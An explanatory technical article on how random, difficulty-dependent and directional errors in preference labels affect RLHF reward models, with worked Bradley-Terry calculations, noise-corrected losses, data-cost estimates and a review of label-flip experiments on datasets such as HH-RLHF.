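# How reward models respond to random and systematic errors in preference labels

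## What is a reward model, and what counts as an error in a preference label?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score predicting how good people would judge the response to be. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn a language model that only predicts text into an assistant whose answers people tend to like. The reward model learns from comparisons in which an annotator, often a paid worker and sometimes another language model, reads two responses to the same prompt and labels the better one. A dataset contains tens or hundreds of thousands of these labels. Some are wrong, and the harm they do depends on how many there are and on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern.

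### From an annotator's choice to a score

Preference data consists of pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better response. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compares four public preference datasets and shows that they otherwise differ a good deal. In some, language models wrote the responses and people ranked them, while in others people also wrote the responses, or a model both wrote and ranked them.

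Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Response A gives a sound answer, about ten minutes, in two sentences. Response B spends three paragraphs on salt, altitude and the age of the egg, and recommends six minutes, which leaves the yolk soft. The annotator picks A. The dataset then records A as "chosen" and B as "rejected", usually without the annotator's reason or how certain they were.

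Engineers commonly build the reward model out of an existing language model by adding one layer that outputs the score. To train it they need a rule that connects scores to labels, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

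P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The predicted chance that A is preferred is 50% if the two scores are equal, 69% if A leads by 0.8, and 95% if A leads by 3. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to both changes no prediction. This means a single score can't show whether a response is good, a weakness that *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) aims to fix.

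Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model gave the recorded label a low probability. For one pair the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, and the label correctly marks A as chosen. A's lead of 0.8 gives the label a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37. If the label is swapped so that B counts as chosen, its probability falls to 0.31 and the loss rises to 1.17. With either label, training raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The strength of this adjustment is one minus the label's probability, which is 0.31 for the correct label and 0.69 for the swapped one. Because the model already ranks this pair correctly, the wrong label causes an adjustment more than twice as strong as the correct label would, in the opposite direction.

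Developers use a reward model's scores in two main ways. In Best-of-N, they draw N responses from a language model and keep the one with the highest score, which leaves the language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model's weights so that it produces high-scoring responses more often. Flaws in the reward model affect both methods. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning amplifies them, because training finds the responses that the reward model overrates.

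Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) states that both RLHF and DPO use the Bradley-Terry model, with a reward function that is explicit in RLHF and implicit in DPO. Swapped labels are a problem for both, but experiments on reward models do not establish how large the problem is under DPO.

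### Accuracy and margin

Researchers test a reward model on preference pairs held out from training. The reward margin of a pair is the score of the response labelled as chosen minus the score of the one labelled as rejected. Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs with a positive margin.

If a reward model's margins on four test pairs are 0.8 (the egg question), 1.5, 0.1 and −0.4, three of the four are positive, so pairwise accuracy is 75%, and the mean margin is 0.5. Dividing every score by ten leaves the ranking and the accuracy unchanged, but the model loses nearly all of its confidence. The mean margin shrinks to 0.05, and the probability that A beats B on the egg question falls from 69% to 52%. Margins have no fixed unit, so it makes sense to compare them only between models of the same design and training recipe.

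Guessing already gives 50%, so above-chance accuracy, which is pairwise accuracy minus 50 percentage points, is more informative. In the example, it is 25 points. If pairwise accuracy falls from 75% to 62.5%, the model loses a sixth of its pairwise accuracy but half of its above-chance accuracy. Shen and colleagues report accuracy after corruption as a percentage of the accuracy before it. On that scale, a model that fell from 75% to pure guessing would still keep two thirds of its accuracy.

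### Random, difficulty-dependent and directional errors

A random error is a wrong label that is equally likely on every pair, for example when an annotator means to click A but clicks B. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) attributes random disagreement to temporary conditions such as inattention and fatigue. Even errors from these causes are not strictly uniform, because a tired annotator probably slips more often on long responses than on short ones. Exactly uniform errors occur mainly in experiments, where a random number generator picks which pairs to mislabel.

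An error is systematic if its probability depends on the pair or the annotator. Difficulty-dependent errors, for example, are more likely when the two responses are close in quality. In the egg example, annotators can easily pick the better response when B recommends six minutes. If B recommended nine, the responses would be nearly equal in quality, and annotators would pick the worse one far more often. Researchers often call errors that vary with the pair "instance-dependent noise", and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes preference data as typically having this kind of noise, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Such errors need not favor one kind of response, since an annotator who cannot tell two responses apart may pick the longer one as often as the shorter.

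The Bradley-Terry formula allows for errors that become less common as the gap between two responses' scores grows. It predicts that the lower-scoring response wins about 48% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and about 5% when it is 3. Uniform random errors fit the formula less well because they occur at the same rate whatever the gap.

Directional error consistently favours one kind of response. Here the annotator skims both answers, takes B's three paragraphs as a sign of care, and marks B. On the next prompt the same annotator again marks the longer answer. In the dataset the egg label looks the same as a misclick, and the bias shows only as a pattern across many pairs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that errors like these concentrate in certain classes of prompt and that raters who work under the same conditions can share them, so a second, similar rater may repeat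 the error instead of catching it. An error can also be both directional and difficulty-dependent, as when an annotator favours the longer answer only when unsure.

The meaning of "systematic" can vary between papers. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) uses the word only for errors that push labels in a consistent and predictable way, and counts errors from ambiguous text as random. Under this definition, errors whose rate depends on difficulty but that don't consistently favor one label would be random.

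Afsharrad and colleagues instead use labels on a seven-step scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Their "systematic shift noise" moves a label one step up or down with equal probability. They say this models annotators who consistently misjudge the strength of a preference, but the shifts favour neither direction, and so neither response. A shift also can't reverse a preference, since it can turn "slightly better" into a tie or "better" but not into "slightly worse". Testing a reward model on this noise therefore doesn't show how it handles errors that consistently favour one direction.

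### Error and legitimate disagreement

A preference label can only be wrong relative to some standard. In the egg example, the standard is what happens when you boil an egg. If the user had instead asked for a kind message to a friend who lost a job, two careful annotators could prefer different responses without either making a mistake.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes annotation errors from human label variation by the reason for the label. An error is a label given for an invalid reason, and better training, clearer guidelines or a better interface can make errors rarer. Human label variation comes from real ambiguity and differences between people, and the paper argues against trying to remove it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly separates noise to fix from signal to keep, but places labelling tasks on a spectrum. The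 distinction considerably changes how many labels count as errors. In two preference datasets with several annotators per pair, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* reports disagreement on over 30% of examples and attributes fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. However, the major public datasets keep only one annotator's choice or a single merged verdict, so a minority opinion can't be distinguished from a misclick.

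*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that an annotator's own opinion can be the standard for whether a label is an error. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. On four trials, the page that asked them to justify their choice showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that presented it as the one they had chosen. Participants raised no objection in 91% of these 200 trials, and some defended the response they had rejected. The result shows how easily people can lose track of a choice once the alternative is out of sight, but it does not show that the original choice was arbitrary. Wu also allows that some participants may have noticed the swap and kept quiet.

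Most experimenters avoid the question of what counts as an error by treating the original labels as correct, swapping some of them, and counting the swapped ones as errors. A few use simulated annotators instead. In *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), each simulated user compares two recorded stretches of behaviour and has a known utility function, so the correct answer is exact. The noisy version of that user combines several distortions. It draws each label with a logistic probability that depends on the difference in utility, which produces difficulty-dependent errors, and then flips the label with a fixed probability, which produces random ones. Simulation makes the correct answer certain but is less realistic, since it includes only the distortions the researchers thought of.

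### The recipe of a flip experiment

Wu also ran a flip experiment, which followed the usual steps. It used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people judged chatbot responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, with 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. For each condition, Wu randomly selected a share of the training pairs, called the flip rate (0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50%), and swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in each. Wu then trained a new reward model on each copy of the data with the same settings and evaluated it on the test pairs, whose labels were unchanged. Wu used five random seeds for one model, DeBERTa-v3-base, and three for another, Gemma-2-2B, which helped separate the effect of the flips from random variation between training runs.

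The test set must keep its original labels because the goal is to measure whether the model still recovers the original ranking. Accuracy on swapped test pairs would partly measure how well the model had learned the errors.

The kind of error an experiment injects depends on how the experimenter chooses which preference labels to swap. Choosing pairs uniformly at random gives random error. Swapping the labels of the pairs with the smallest reward margins gives difficulty-dependent error, and swapping only the labels that favored the shorter response gives directional error.

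Small variations in the uniform rule hardly matter. Shen and colleagues flip each pair with probability p, while *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) follows the other common protocol and flips an exact number of pairs. On a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, with p at 10%, the first method would almost always flip between 9.8% and 10.2% of the pairs.

Swapping a label is different from replacing it with a random one, as experiments on image classifiers often do. With only two possible labels, a random replacement is correct half the time, so replacing 30% of labels gives a flip rate of 15%. Random swaps are most destructive at a flip rate of 50%, where the labels carry no information. Above 50%, they would teach the reverse ranking. In Wu, "preference flip rate" means the share of test pairs that the corrupted and uncorrupted models rank differently,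 not the share of labels the experimenter swapped.

The original labels also contain errors. Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF has more baseline noise than other datasets, and the estimates in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* range from minor discrepancies to nearly 50%. Flipping labels at random adds fewer errors than the number of flips, because some flips correct labels that were already wrong. If a share e of the original labels is wrong and the experimenter flips a share p at random, the total share of wrong labels is e + p − 2ep. With e at 20%, the condition recorded as 0% noise has 20% wrong labels, and flipping 30% of the labels raises the total to 38%.

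The same reasoning applies to the test pairs. If a random 20% of their labels are wrong, a perfect reward model would score 80%, and a model that scores 70% may be more accurate than that. But if annotators favoured long answers in both the training and test pairs, a reward model that learned this bias would score higher on the test because of it.

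## Why would random errors cancel out and directional errors not?

A reward model's scores are fitted to all the labels together, so errors affect them by changing how often one kind of response beats another. Uniform random flips move each of these proportions towards one half but never past it. Directional errors can move a proportion past one half, reversing which kind is preferred, and adding more labels with the same errors doesn't correct this.

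### What random flips do to one pair

Take the two answers about boiling an egg again, and suppose that a share p of careful annotators would prefer answer A. A random number generator then flips each label with probability ε. A label in the dataset can favour A in two ways. Either the annotator preferred A and the label stayed as it was, which has probability (1 − ε)p, or the annotator preferred B and the label flipped, which has probability ε(1 − p). The share of labels for A is the sum:

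observed share = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to A's lead:

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

If p is 69% and ε is 20%, A's share of the labels falls to 61.4%. Its lead over an even split shrinks from 19 points to 11.4, or 60% of its original size. The lead is 3.8 points when 40% of the labels are flipped and zero at 50%, but A keeps its majority at any flip rate below 50%. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses the same formula for the preferences expected in noisy data.

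Random errors cancel exactly only if the two answers start with equal numbers of labels. If A starts with more, more of its labels get flipped, so its lead shrinks. Random errors therefore weaken real preferences but do not create new ones.

A single label per pair doesn't show what share of labels would favor each answer to the egg question. But the reward model pools labels across pairs because it scores every response with the same weights. Thousands of other pairs also compare an accurate answer with an inaccurate one, and their labels act as repeated votes on how much to reward accuracy. The formula applies to those votes as it does to repeated labels on one pair.

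The flip rate does not have to be the same for every pair. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved that the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the clean labels, as long as each example's flip rate is below one half and the same for both possible labels. Errors concentrated on hard pairs can meet these conditions. A bias toward longer answers can't, because it flips labels that should favour the shorter answer but not those that should favour the longer one.

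### Why the scores can still come out wrong

The argument so far concerns which answer wins a majority. A reward model has the harder task of finding one score per response that accounts for all the comparisons at once, and random flips interfere with that.

Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the upward and downward adjustments to a pair's margin balance when the predicted probability equals the observed share. The margin then settles at the log-odds of that share, log(share / (1 − share)). Without flips, the egg question has a margin of 0.8. With 20% flips, the share is 61.4% and the margin settles at 0.46. The margin of a clear-cut pair falls proportionally further, from 3 to 1.22. No pair's margin can settle above 1.39, because 20% of the labels are flipped even when the preference is unanimous.

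Random flips shrink large margins by a larger factor than small ones, so the margins stop adding up and the Bradley-Terry model no longer fits exactly. If all margins shrank by the same factor, the model would still fit, with every score on a smaller scale. Suppose three responses have true scores of 3, 1.5 and 0. With 20% flips, each neighbouring pair shows log-odds of 0.80, which implies a margin of 1.60 between the best and the worst. Direct comparisons of the best and the worst show 1.22, and no set of scores satisfies both. Chowdhury and colleagues note more generally that flips change the log-odds of a preference, and they treat the change as a bias that ordinary training passes on to the model.

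The result depends on which responses the annotators compared. If they compared all three pairs equally often, the fit is a compromise. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines a natural compromise for preferences that break the Bradley-Terry form as the scores whose differences come closest, in squared error, to the observed log-odds. Here, neighbouring scores are 0.67 apart, which is too close together, but their order is right.

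Random label flips can reverse the order of two responses when the pattern of comparisons is uneven. Suppose four responses W, X, Y and Z have true scores of 3.0, 2.8, 1.4 and 0, and annotators compare only W with Z, X with Y, and Y with Z. With 20% of labels flipped, the fitted model puts W 1.22 above Z. It puts X 0.76 above Y and Y 0.76 above Z, so X scores 1.52 above Z and ranks higher than W, although W is the better response. More labels of the same three comparisons won't help, since the model already fits them perfectly, but direct comparisons of W with X would. Few datasets compare four answers to one prompt this unevenly, but a reward model also links pairs through features that their responses share, and those links may be uneven too.

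Statistical simulations in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) show a related weakness in the usual maximum-likelihood fit for estimating scores, which assumes logistic noise. The paper compares this fit with a method that leaves the noise distribution unspecified. The usual fit was less biased in most cases when the noise matched its assumption. With other noise, the alternative had almost no bias, while the usual fit missed one score by more than 0.16. The simulations changed the noise distribution but flipped no labels. One of the other distributions was also logistic, but with a different spread, so part of the bias may be a change of scale that doesn't affect the ranking.

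The distortion comes from the shape of the loss. Write ℓ(m) for the loss on a pair with margin m when the label is right, and ℓ(−m) for the loss when it is swapped. With flips at rate ε, the average loss is (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m). Suppose that ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) always equals the same constant K. Then the average becomes

(1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK

which is the clean loss multiplied by 1 − 2ε, plus a constant that no change in the scores can affect. The scores that minimise the noisy loss also minimise the clean one. The Bradley-Terry loss does not have this property. Its two parts add up to 1.54 at a margin of 0.8 and to 3.10 at a margin of 3, so flips penalise confident predictions more than cautious ones.

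*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes training with losses whose values at m and −m have a constant sum, such as the sigmoid loss, σ(−m). It also proves that a reward which ranks all responses correctly is enough for reinforcement learning to improve on the starting model, even if the sizes of the scores are wrong. However, most of these losses are non-convex, which makes them harder to optimise. The sigmoid loss also keeps falling as a correct margin grows, so its margins no longer translate into probabilities.

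Menon and colleagues' guarantee also assumes a model flexible enough to give each example its own best prediction. They cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio showing that linear models trained on a broad class of convex losses can end up hardly better than guessing when labels are flipped uniformly at random. Fine-tuning a whole language model allows far more flexibility than a linear model has, but freezing the language model and training only the scoring layer is closer to the case Long and Servedio studied.

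### The price in data

Flips leave a majority in place but make it harder to detect. Suppose the dataset holds n labels on pairs of the same kind. The observed share q varies by chance around its expected value with a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n), which for close pairs is roughly 1/(2√n). Flips multiply the lead by 1 − 2ε and barely change this error. To make the lead stand out as clearly as before, √n has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), and n by its square:

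labels needed with flips ≈ labels needed without flips × 1/(1 − 2ε)²

The factor is larger for clear-cut pairs. When annotators split 95 to 5 on a pair, its clean labels vary very little, so flips add proportionally more variation. The exact factor is q(1 − q) / [p(1 − p)(1 − 2ε)²], where p is again the share without flips.

| Flip rate | Part of the lead that survives | Labels needed for close pairs | Labels needed for pairs decided 95 to 5 |
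|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times | 10 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times | 29 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times | 127 times |

The last column looks worse than it is, because clear-cut pairs need few labels to begin with. If annotators split 55 to 45, it takes about 400 clean labels to put the observed share two standard errors from one half, and about 1,100 with 20% flips. If they split 95 to 5, it takes one clean label or about ten noisy ones by the same calculation. Close pairs therefore need most of the extra labels, even though their multiplier is smaller.

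The same factor appears in the theory of direct preference optimisation. Chowdhury and colleagues start from a corrected loss that Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, had devised for ordinary classification:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss on the recorded label − ε × loss on the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

On the egg question, where the ordinary losses were 0.37 and 1.17, a flip rate of 20% gives a corrected loss of 0.10 for the correct label and 1.44 for the swapped one. Since the label is correct 80% of the time, the corrected loss averages 0.37, the same as the loss on the clean label. The correction works only on average, because each wrong label now pushes the model harder than before, and the additional data is needed partly to average out this extra variation.

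For a model whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that training with the corrected loss leaves an error in the learned parameters of order

(1/(γβ(1 − 2ε))) · √(d/n)

d is the number of parameters, n is the number of preference pairs, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. γ is the logistic function's smallest slope over the possible score differences, so it is tiny when some pairs are very clear-cut. The shortfall in reward relative to the best possible policy is of the same order times √κ, where κ is large if the starting model's responses cover some features poorly. The paper's abstract gives only the short form, (1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n). To keep the shortfall fixed as ε grows, n must rise by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², as in the table.

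The bound applies to the corrected loss, so it does not show that plain direct preference optimisation would do as well with the same data. It also assumes that the pairs cover the features well enough and that the developer knows ε, which the paper suggests estimating by cross-validation. It is an upper bound, so the actual error may be smaller.

van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, supply a bound from the other side. They prove that some data penalty is unavoidable whatever the learning algorithm. Their general lower bound corresponds to a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε) in the number of labels, or 1.7 at 20% flips, compared with 2.8 from the squared formula. They do not know whether their upper or their lower bound causes the general gap, but report that it closes in specific cases. For close pairs, the calculation behind the table gives the square directly.

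Im and Li (2025) also derive a (1 − 2ε)² term in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, using a different analysis. They study training that stops after a limited number of steps, as it usually does in practice, and assume that the model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters, one for each preferred answer. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error stays near zero until the flip rate is close to one half, and the flip rate at which the error starts to rise gets closer to one half as the dataset grows. If the clusters are loose, the number of labels must grow at least as fast as 1/(c²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithmic terms, where c measures how tight the clusters are.

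Im and Li then trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on two of Anthropic's sets of questions about a model's dispositions, one about its willingness to make a certain kind of trade and the other about its desire to remove safety precautions. In the model's representations, the two answers were more than three times as far apart on the trade questions as on the safety questions, and accuracy on the trade questions held up at higher flip rates. When half the labels are flipped, the theory predicts an error rate of one half on both sets. The two clusters are a strong simplification of open-ended preference data, where responses differ in many ways.

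Chowdhury and colleagues also tested their correction on 10,000 pairs of film reviews. A sentiment classifier labelled the more positive review in each pair as preferred, and the researchers then flipped each label at random with a probability of 40%. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a small older model, and used the same classifier to score the reviews it wrote. Direct preference optimisation reached a mean score of 0.99 on clean labels and 0.88 on noisy ones, and the corrected loss restored it to 0.99. When they trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.99 with clean labels, 0.78 with noisy ones and 0.94 with the correction. The conditions favoured the method, because every label was equally likely to be flipped and the researchers had already removed nearly tied pairs.

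### What changes when the errors favour one side

Suppose the longer response is better in exactly half of 10,000 preference pairs. Correct labels would show 5,000 wins each for the longer and shorter responses. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, about 500 of the longer response's wins become losses, and about 500 of its losses become wins. The longer response still wins about 5,000 times, give or take 30.

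Suppose instead that annotators make the same number of errors, 1,000, but only on pairs in which the shorter response is better. The longer response now wins 6,000 times, so its log-odds of winning are log(6,000/4,000), or 0.41, where correct labels would have given zero. A reward model whose only input was which response was longer would learn to score the longer one 0.41 higher. An actual reward model processes the whole text and can score accuracy separately, so it may attribute part of the error to features that accompany length, such as caveats and extra examples. To fit the labels, it still has to attribute the error to some features, because the labels favour longer responses more than they should.

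With 10,000 pairs, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.02, and with a million pairs of the same kind it is about 0.002. Extra data makes the estimate of 0.41 more precise but does not move it towards zero.

The effect on a single pair shows why the earlier argument breaks down. Let λ be the probability that an annotator who ought to pick the shorter response picks the longer one. All other labels are correct. If a share p of careful annotators prefers the longer response, its observed share is

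p + λ(1 − p)

In the example, λ is 20% because annotators get 1,000 of 5,000 such pairs wrong. If careful annotators prefer the shorter response 60% of the time, the biased labels favour the longer one 52% of the time, and the model learns the wrong ranking. Randomly flipping 10% of all labels would produce the same number of errors across the dataset, but the shorter response would still win 58% of the labels. When everyone agrees that the shorter response is better, it wins 80% of the biased labels. The biased labels reverse a pair's ranking only when careful annotators prefer the shorter response between 50% and 62.5% of the time.

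Corrections designed for random flips make this worse. Someone who knows that 10% of the labels are wrong and assumes the errors are random would invert the flip formula and calculate the clean share as (0.6 − 0.1)/0.8, or 62.5%. This raises the log-odds in favour of length from 0.41 to 0.51. Random errors weaken real preferences, so the correction enlarges the observed preference for length, even though the errors created it.

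Directional errors don't cancel out even when annotators work independently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* shows this with a simple model. If a share f of the labels comes from annotators whose chance of preferring some kind of response has shifted by δ, the overall chance shifts by fδ, however many annotators there are. If f is a fifth and δ is 15 percentage points, a pair that should split 50 to 50 splits 53 to 47. This shifts the log-odds by 0.12, and later training of the language model can enlarge that advantage.

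Correlation between annotators also reduces how much information each new label adds. The paper uses the design effect, a standard formula from survey statistics. If annotators work in groups of m and their judgements within a group have a correlation of ρ, then N annotators carry as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand annotators who each give one label carry as much information as about 48 independent ones. If their shared errors favour no side, adding more groups will eventually average them out, but far more slowly than if the labels were independent. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured this correlation among the annotators who label preference data.

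### How a shuffled display order turns a bias into random error

Some annotators tend to pick whichever response they see first. This error is directional in the interface, but whether it is also directional in the dataset depends on how the developer orders the responses in each pair.

Suppose an annotator always judges correctly when the better response is on top, but picks the top one by mistake with probability b when the better response is underneath. The interface tosses a coin to decide which response goes on top. For any pair, the better response is underneath half the time, so the chance of a wrong label is

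½ × 0 + ½ × b = b/2

The flip rate is the same for every pair, regardless of which response is better or what either contains, so the errors are random. With b at 20%, the flip rate is 10%. In about 2,500 of the 10,000 pairs, the longer response is better and shown underneath, which leads to 500 errors against it. In another 2,500, the shorter response is better and shown underneath, which leads to 500 errors in the longer response's favor. The errors cancel, so the longer response still wins about 5,000 times. The developer needs about 1.6 times as many labels on close pairs, but the bias stays out of the scores.

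The reward model must also have no access to the display order. A standard reward model scores each response separately, so swapping the two responses only changes the sign of the margin, and the model cannot represent which one was on top. A model that reads both responses in sequence and then names the better one could learn the position habit from the labels. If the dataset records the order, the analyst can also estimate the habit and remove it. To do this, statisticians have added order effects to the Bradley-Terry model, whose uses include taste tests and sports, as Butler recounts in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions*.

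Nishimori and colleagues state a more general version of the result. Let π be the share of pairs in which the first-listed response is really better, ε₁ the error rate on those pairs, and ε₂ the error rate on the rest. For any model whose margin changes sign when the responses swap places, they argue that training on these labels is equivalent to training with random flips at a rate of

πε₁ + (1 − π)ε₂

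In one illustration, the first-listed response is better in 80% of pairs. Annotators label all of those pairs correctly but get half of the others wrong. The overall error rate is the same as if 10% of all labels were flipped at random.

The informal statement of this result requires only the change of sign, but the original order must also be unrelated to what the responses contain. Suppose the interface always puts the longer response on top in the 10,000 pairs. Annotators with b at 20% then make all of their 1,000 errors in favour of length, as in the directional example. The formula again gives ½ × 0 + ½ × 20% = 10%, but the longer response wins 6,000 pairs, and shuffling the stored order afterwards doesn't change that.

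In one of the paper's examples, an annotator favours GPT-4's outputs over those of an older model regardless of quality. Shuffling the order of every pair doesn't remove this bias, because it depends on the response rather than its position on the screen. The labels still favour GPT-4's style, so a reward model that can recognise the style will reward it.

Annotators' position habits are probably less uniform than the coin-toss calculation assumes. They are more likely to fall back on the top response when the two seem equally good, and in that case shuffling the order produces errors concentrated on close pairs. These errors still favour neither response, so the better one gets most of the labels. Developers can also shuffle anything else the interface assigns, such as the side of the screen or a pair's place in the work queue. They can't shuffle length, because it is part of the text that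 the reward model scores.

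## How accurate do reward models remain when labels are flipped at random?

Random flips below 50% shrink majorities without overturning them, so with enough data a reward model should still rank most pairs correctly. Because real datasets are finite, only experiments can show the flip rate at which accuracy starts to fall. The usual answer, 30 to 40%, comes from Shen and colleagues. Their result looks weaker when accuracy is rescaled so that random guessing scores zero, and in a later test, accuracy fell sharply on one dataset at a flip rate of only 20%.

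### Where the 30 to 40% figure comes from

Shen and colleagues trained reward models on four public datasets of about 30,000 to 200,000 pairs each: Anthropic's HH-RLHF; UltraFeedback, in which language models wrote and ranked the responses; LMSYS, which holds votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers; and SafeRLHF, from Peking University, which focuses on safety. They dropped ties from LMSYS and excluded examples longer than 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

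They built the reward models out of four open language models. The smallest, OPT-350M, has 350 million parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. TinyLlama has about 1 billion and Llama2-7B has 7 billion. Llama2-7B-Chat is the same size, but its developer, Meta, had already fine-tuned it as an assistant. For each combination of model and dataset, they report accuracy on held-out pairs at a 30% flip rate as a share of the model's peak accuracy:

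| Training dataset | OPT-350M | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that performance stays unaffected until the flip rate reaches 30 to 40%, and they call all four datasets "extremely noise invariant". "Unaffected" is too strong, since every combination in their table lost at least 4.6% of its peak accuracy. But fifteen of the sixteen kept more than 84% of their peak, which is a lot when nearly a third of the labels are wrong.

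They found the same pattern on RewardBench, a public benchmark that tests reward models on pairs of responses where one is agreed to be better. Scores in its Chat and Safety categories barely changed until the flip rate reached 40%. In the other two categories, Chat Hard and Reasoning, most of the models scored too low even with the original labels for a proper comparison of noise levels, so the result covers only Chat and Safety.

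They attribute this to flips making a reward model less certain without changing which response it prefers. As the flip rate rose, the predicted probabilities that the better response wins clustered more closely around 50%, to some extent for every model and dataset. Accuracy doesn't measure this loss of confidence. The shift matches the theory, in which flipping 20% of labels lowers the egg question's probability from 69% to 61%.

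### Why calibration improved as the labels got worse

Shen and colleagues also measured expected calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with its results. They sort predictions into bins by predicted probability, find the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of cases in which the predicted outcome happened, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. On RewardBench pairs, the error fell from 0.183 with UltraFeedback's original labels to 0.086 at a 30% flip rate.

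The wrong labels probably brought predictions closer to the truth because the original model was overconfident. Suppose that, in a group of pairs, it gives its preferred responses a 95% chance of being better but ranks only 77% of the pairs correctly, a gap of 18 points. At a 30% flip rate, even a unanimous preference appears in only 70% of the labels, so training pulls the model's probabilities towards 50%. If the model now gives the same group 68% and ranks 75% correctly, the gap is 7 points, although the ranking is slightly worse.

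Random flips would increase the calibration error of a model that was already well calibrated. At a 30% flip rate, its predictions for pairs that should get 90% would drop to 66%, a gap of 24 points. The fall in calibration error on UltraFeedback therefore suggests that the model was overconfident at the start, perhaps because RewardBench pairs differ from the training pairs.

A model that has learned nothing can also have a low calibration error. Shen and colleagues enter every test pair twice, once in each order, so the first-listed response is better in exactly half of the entries. A model that always predicts 50% then has a calibration error of zero, even though it can't rank any pair. Shen and colleagues point out this weakness. Because of it, the drop in calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086 doesn't show that the noisy reward model was more useful.

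### What remains above guessing

The table gives shares of the whole accuracy, including the 50 points that guessing earns. If a model's clean accuracy is a% and it keeps a share s of that, the share of above-chance accuracy it keeps is

(s × a − 50) / (a − 50)

Shen and colleagues plot the clean accuracies without printing the values, so converting the 78.9% to an accuracy requires assuming a starting value. If Llama2-7B reached 70% on HH-RLHF with the original labels, keeping 78.9% of that would leave it at about 55%. Its margin over guessing would fall from 20 points to 5, about a quarter of what it was.

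The assumption of 70% is plausible. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, measured 68.05% on HH-RLHF for a reward model built from Llama3-3B, a smaller but newer model. The share of its learning that Llama2-7B retained depends heavily on its clean accuracy. It is 9% if the clean accuracy was 65%, and 37% if it was 75%. In all three cases, the model lost most of what it had learned from HH-RLHF.

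With a clean accuracy of 70% in every cell of the table, the models kept 73 to 84% of their above-chance accuracy on UltraFeedback and LMSYS, 47 to 80% on SafeRLHF, and 26 to 74% on HH-RLHF. The claim that reward models tolerate random label flips holds fairly well on UltraFeedback and LMSYS, but it fails for Llama2-7B on the other two datasets.

The original measure also makes weak models look more robust than they are. A model that falls from 70% to 55% keeps 79% of its accuracy, while one that falls from 60% to 55% keeps 92%, although both end up 5 points above chance. If OPT-350M started at 62% on HH-RLHF, the 88.6% in the table would mean that it kept 41% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 60% if it started at 70%. Comparing models in the table therefore requires knowing each one's clean accuracy.

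A fall in accuracy from 70% to 55% also conflicts with the explanation that flips add uncertainty without reversing predictions, because at least 15 of every 100 test pairs must have changed from the right order to the wrong one. Predictions bunched near 50% can cause these reversals, since a small error in either of two nearly equal scores can swap their order.

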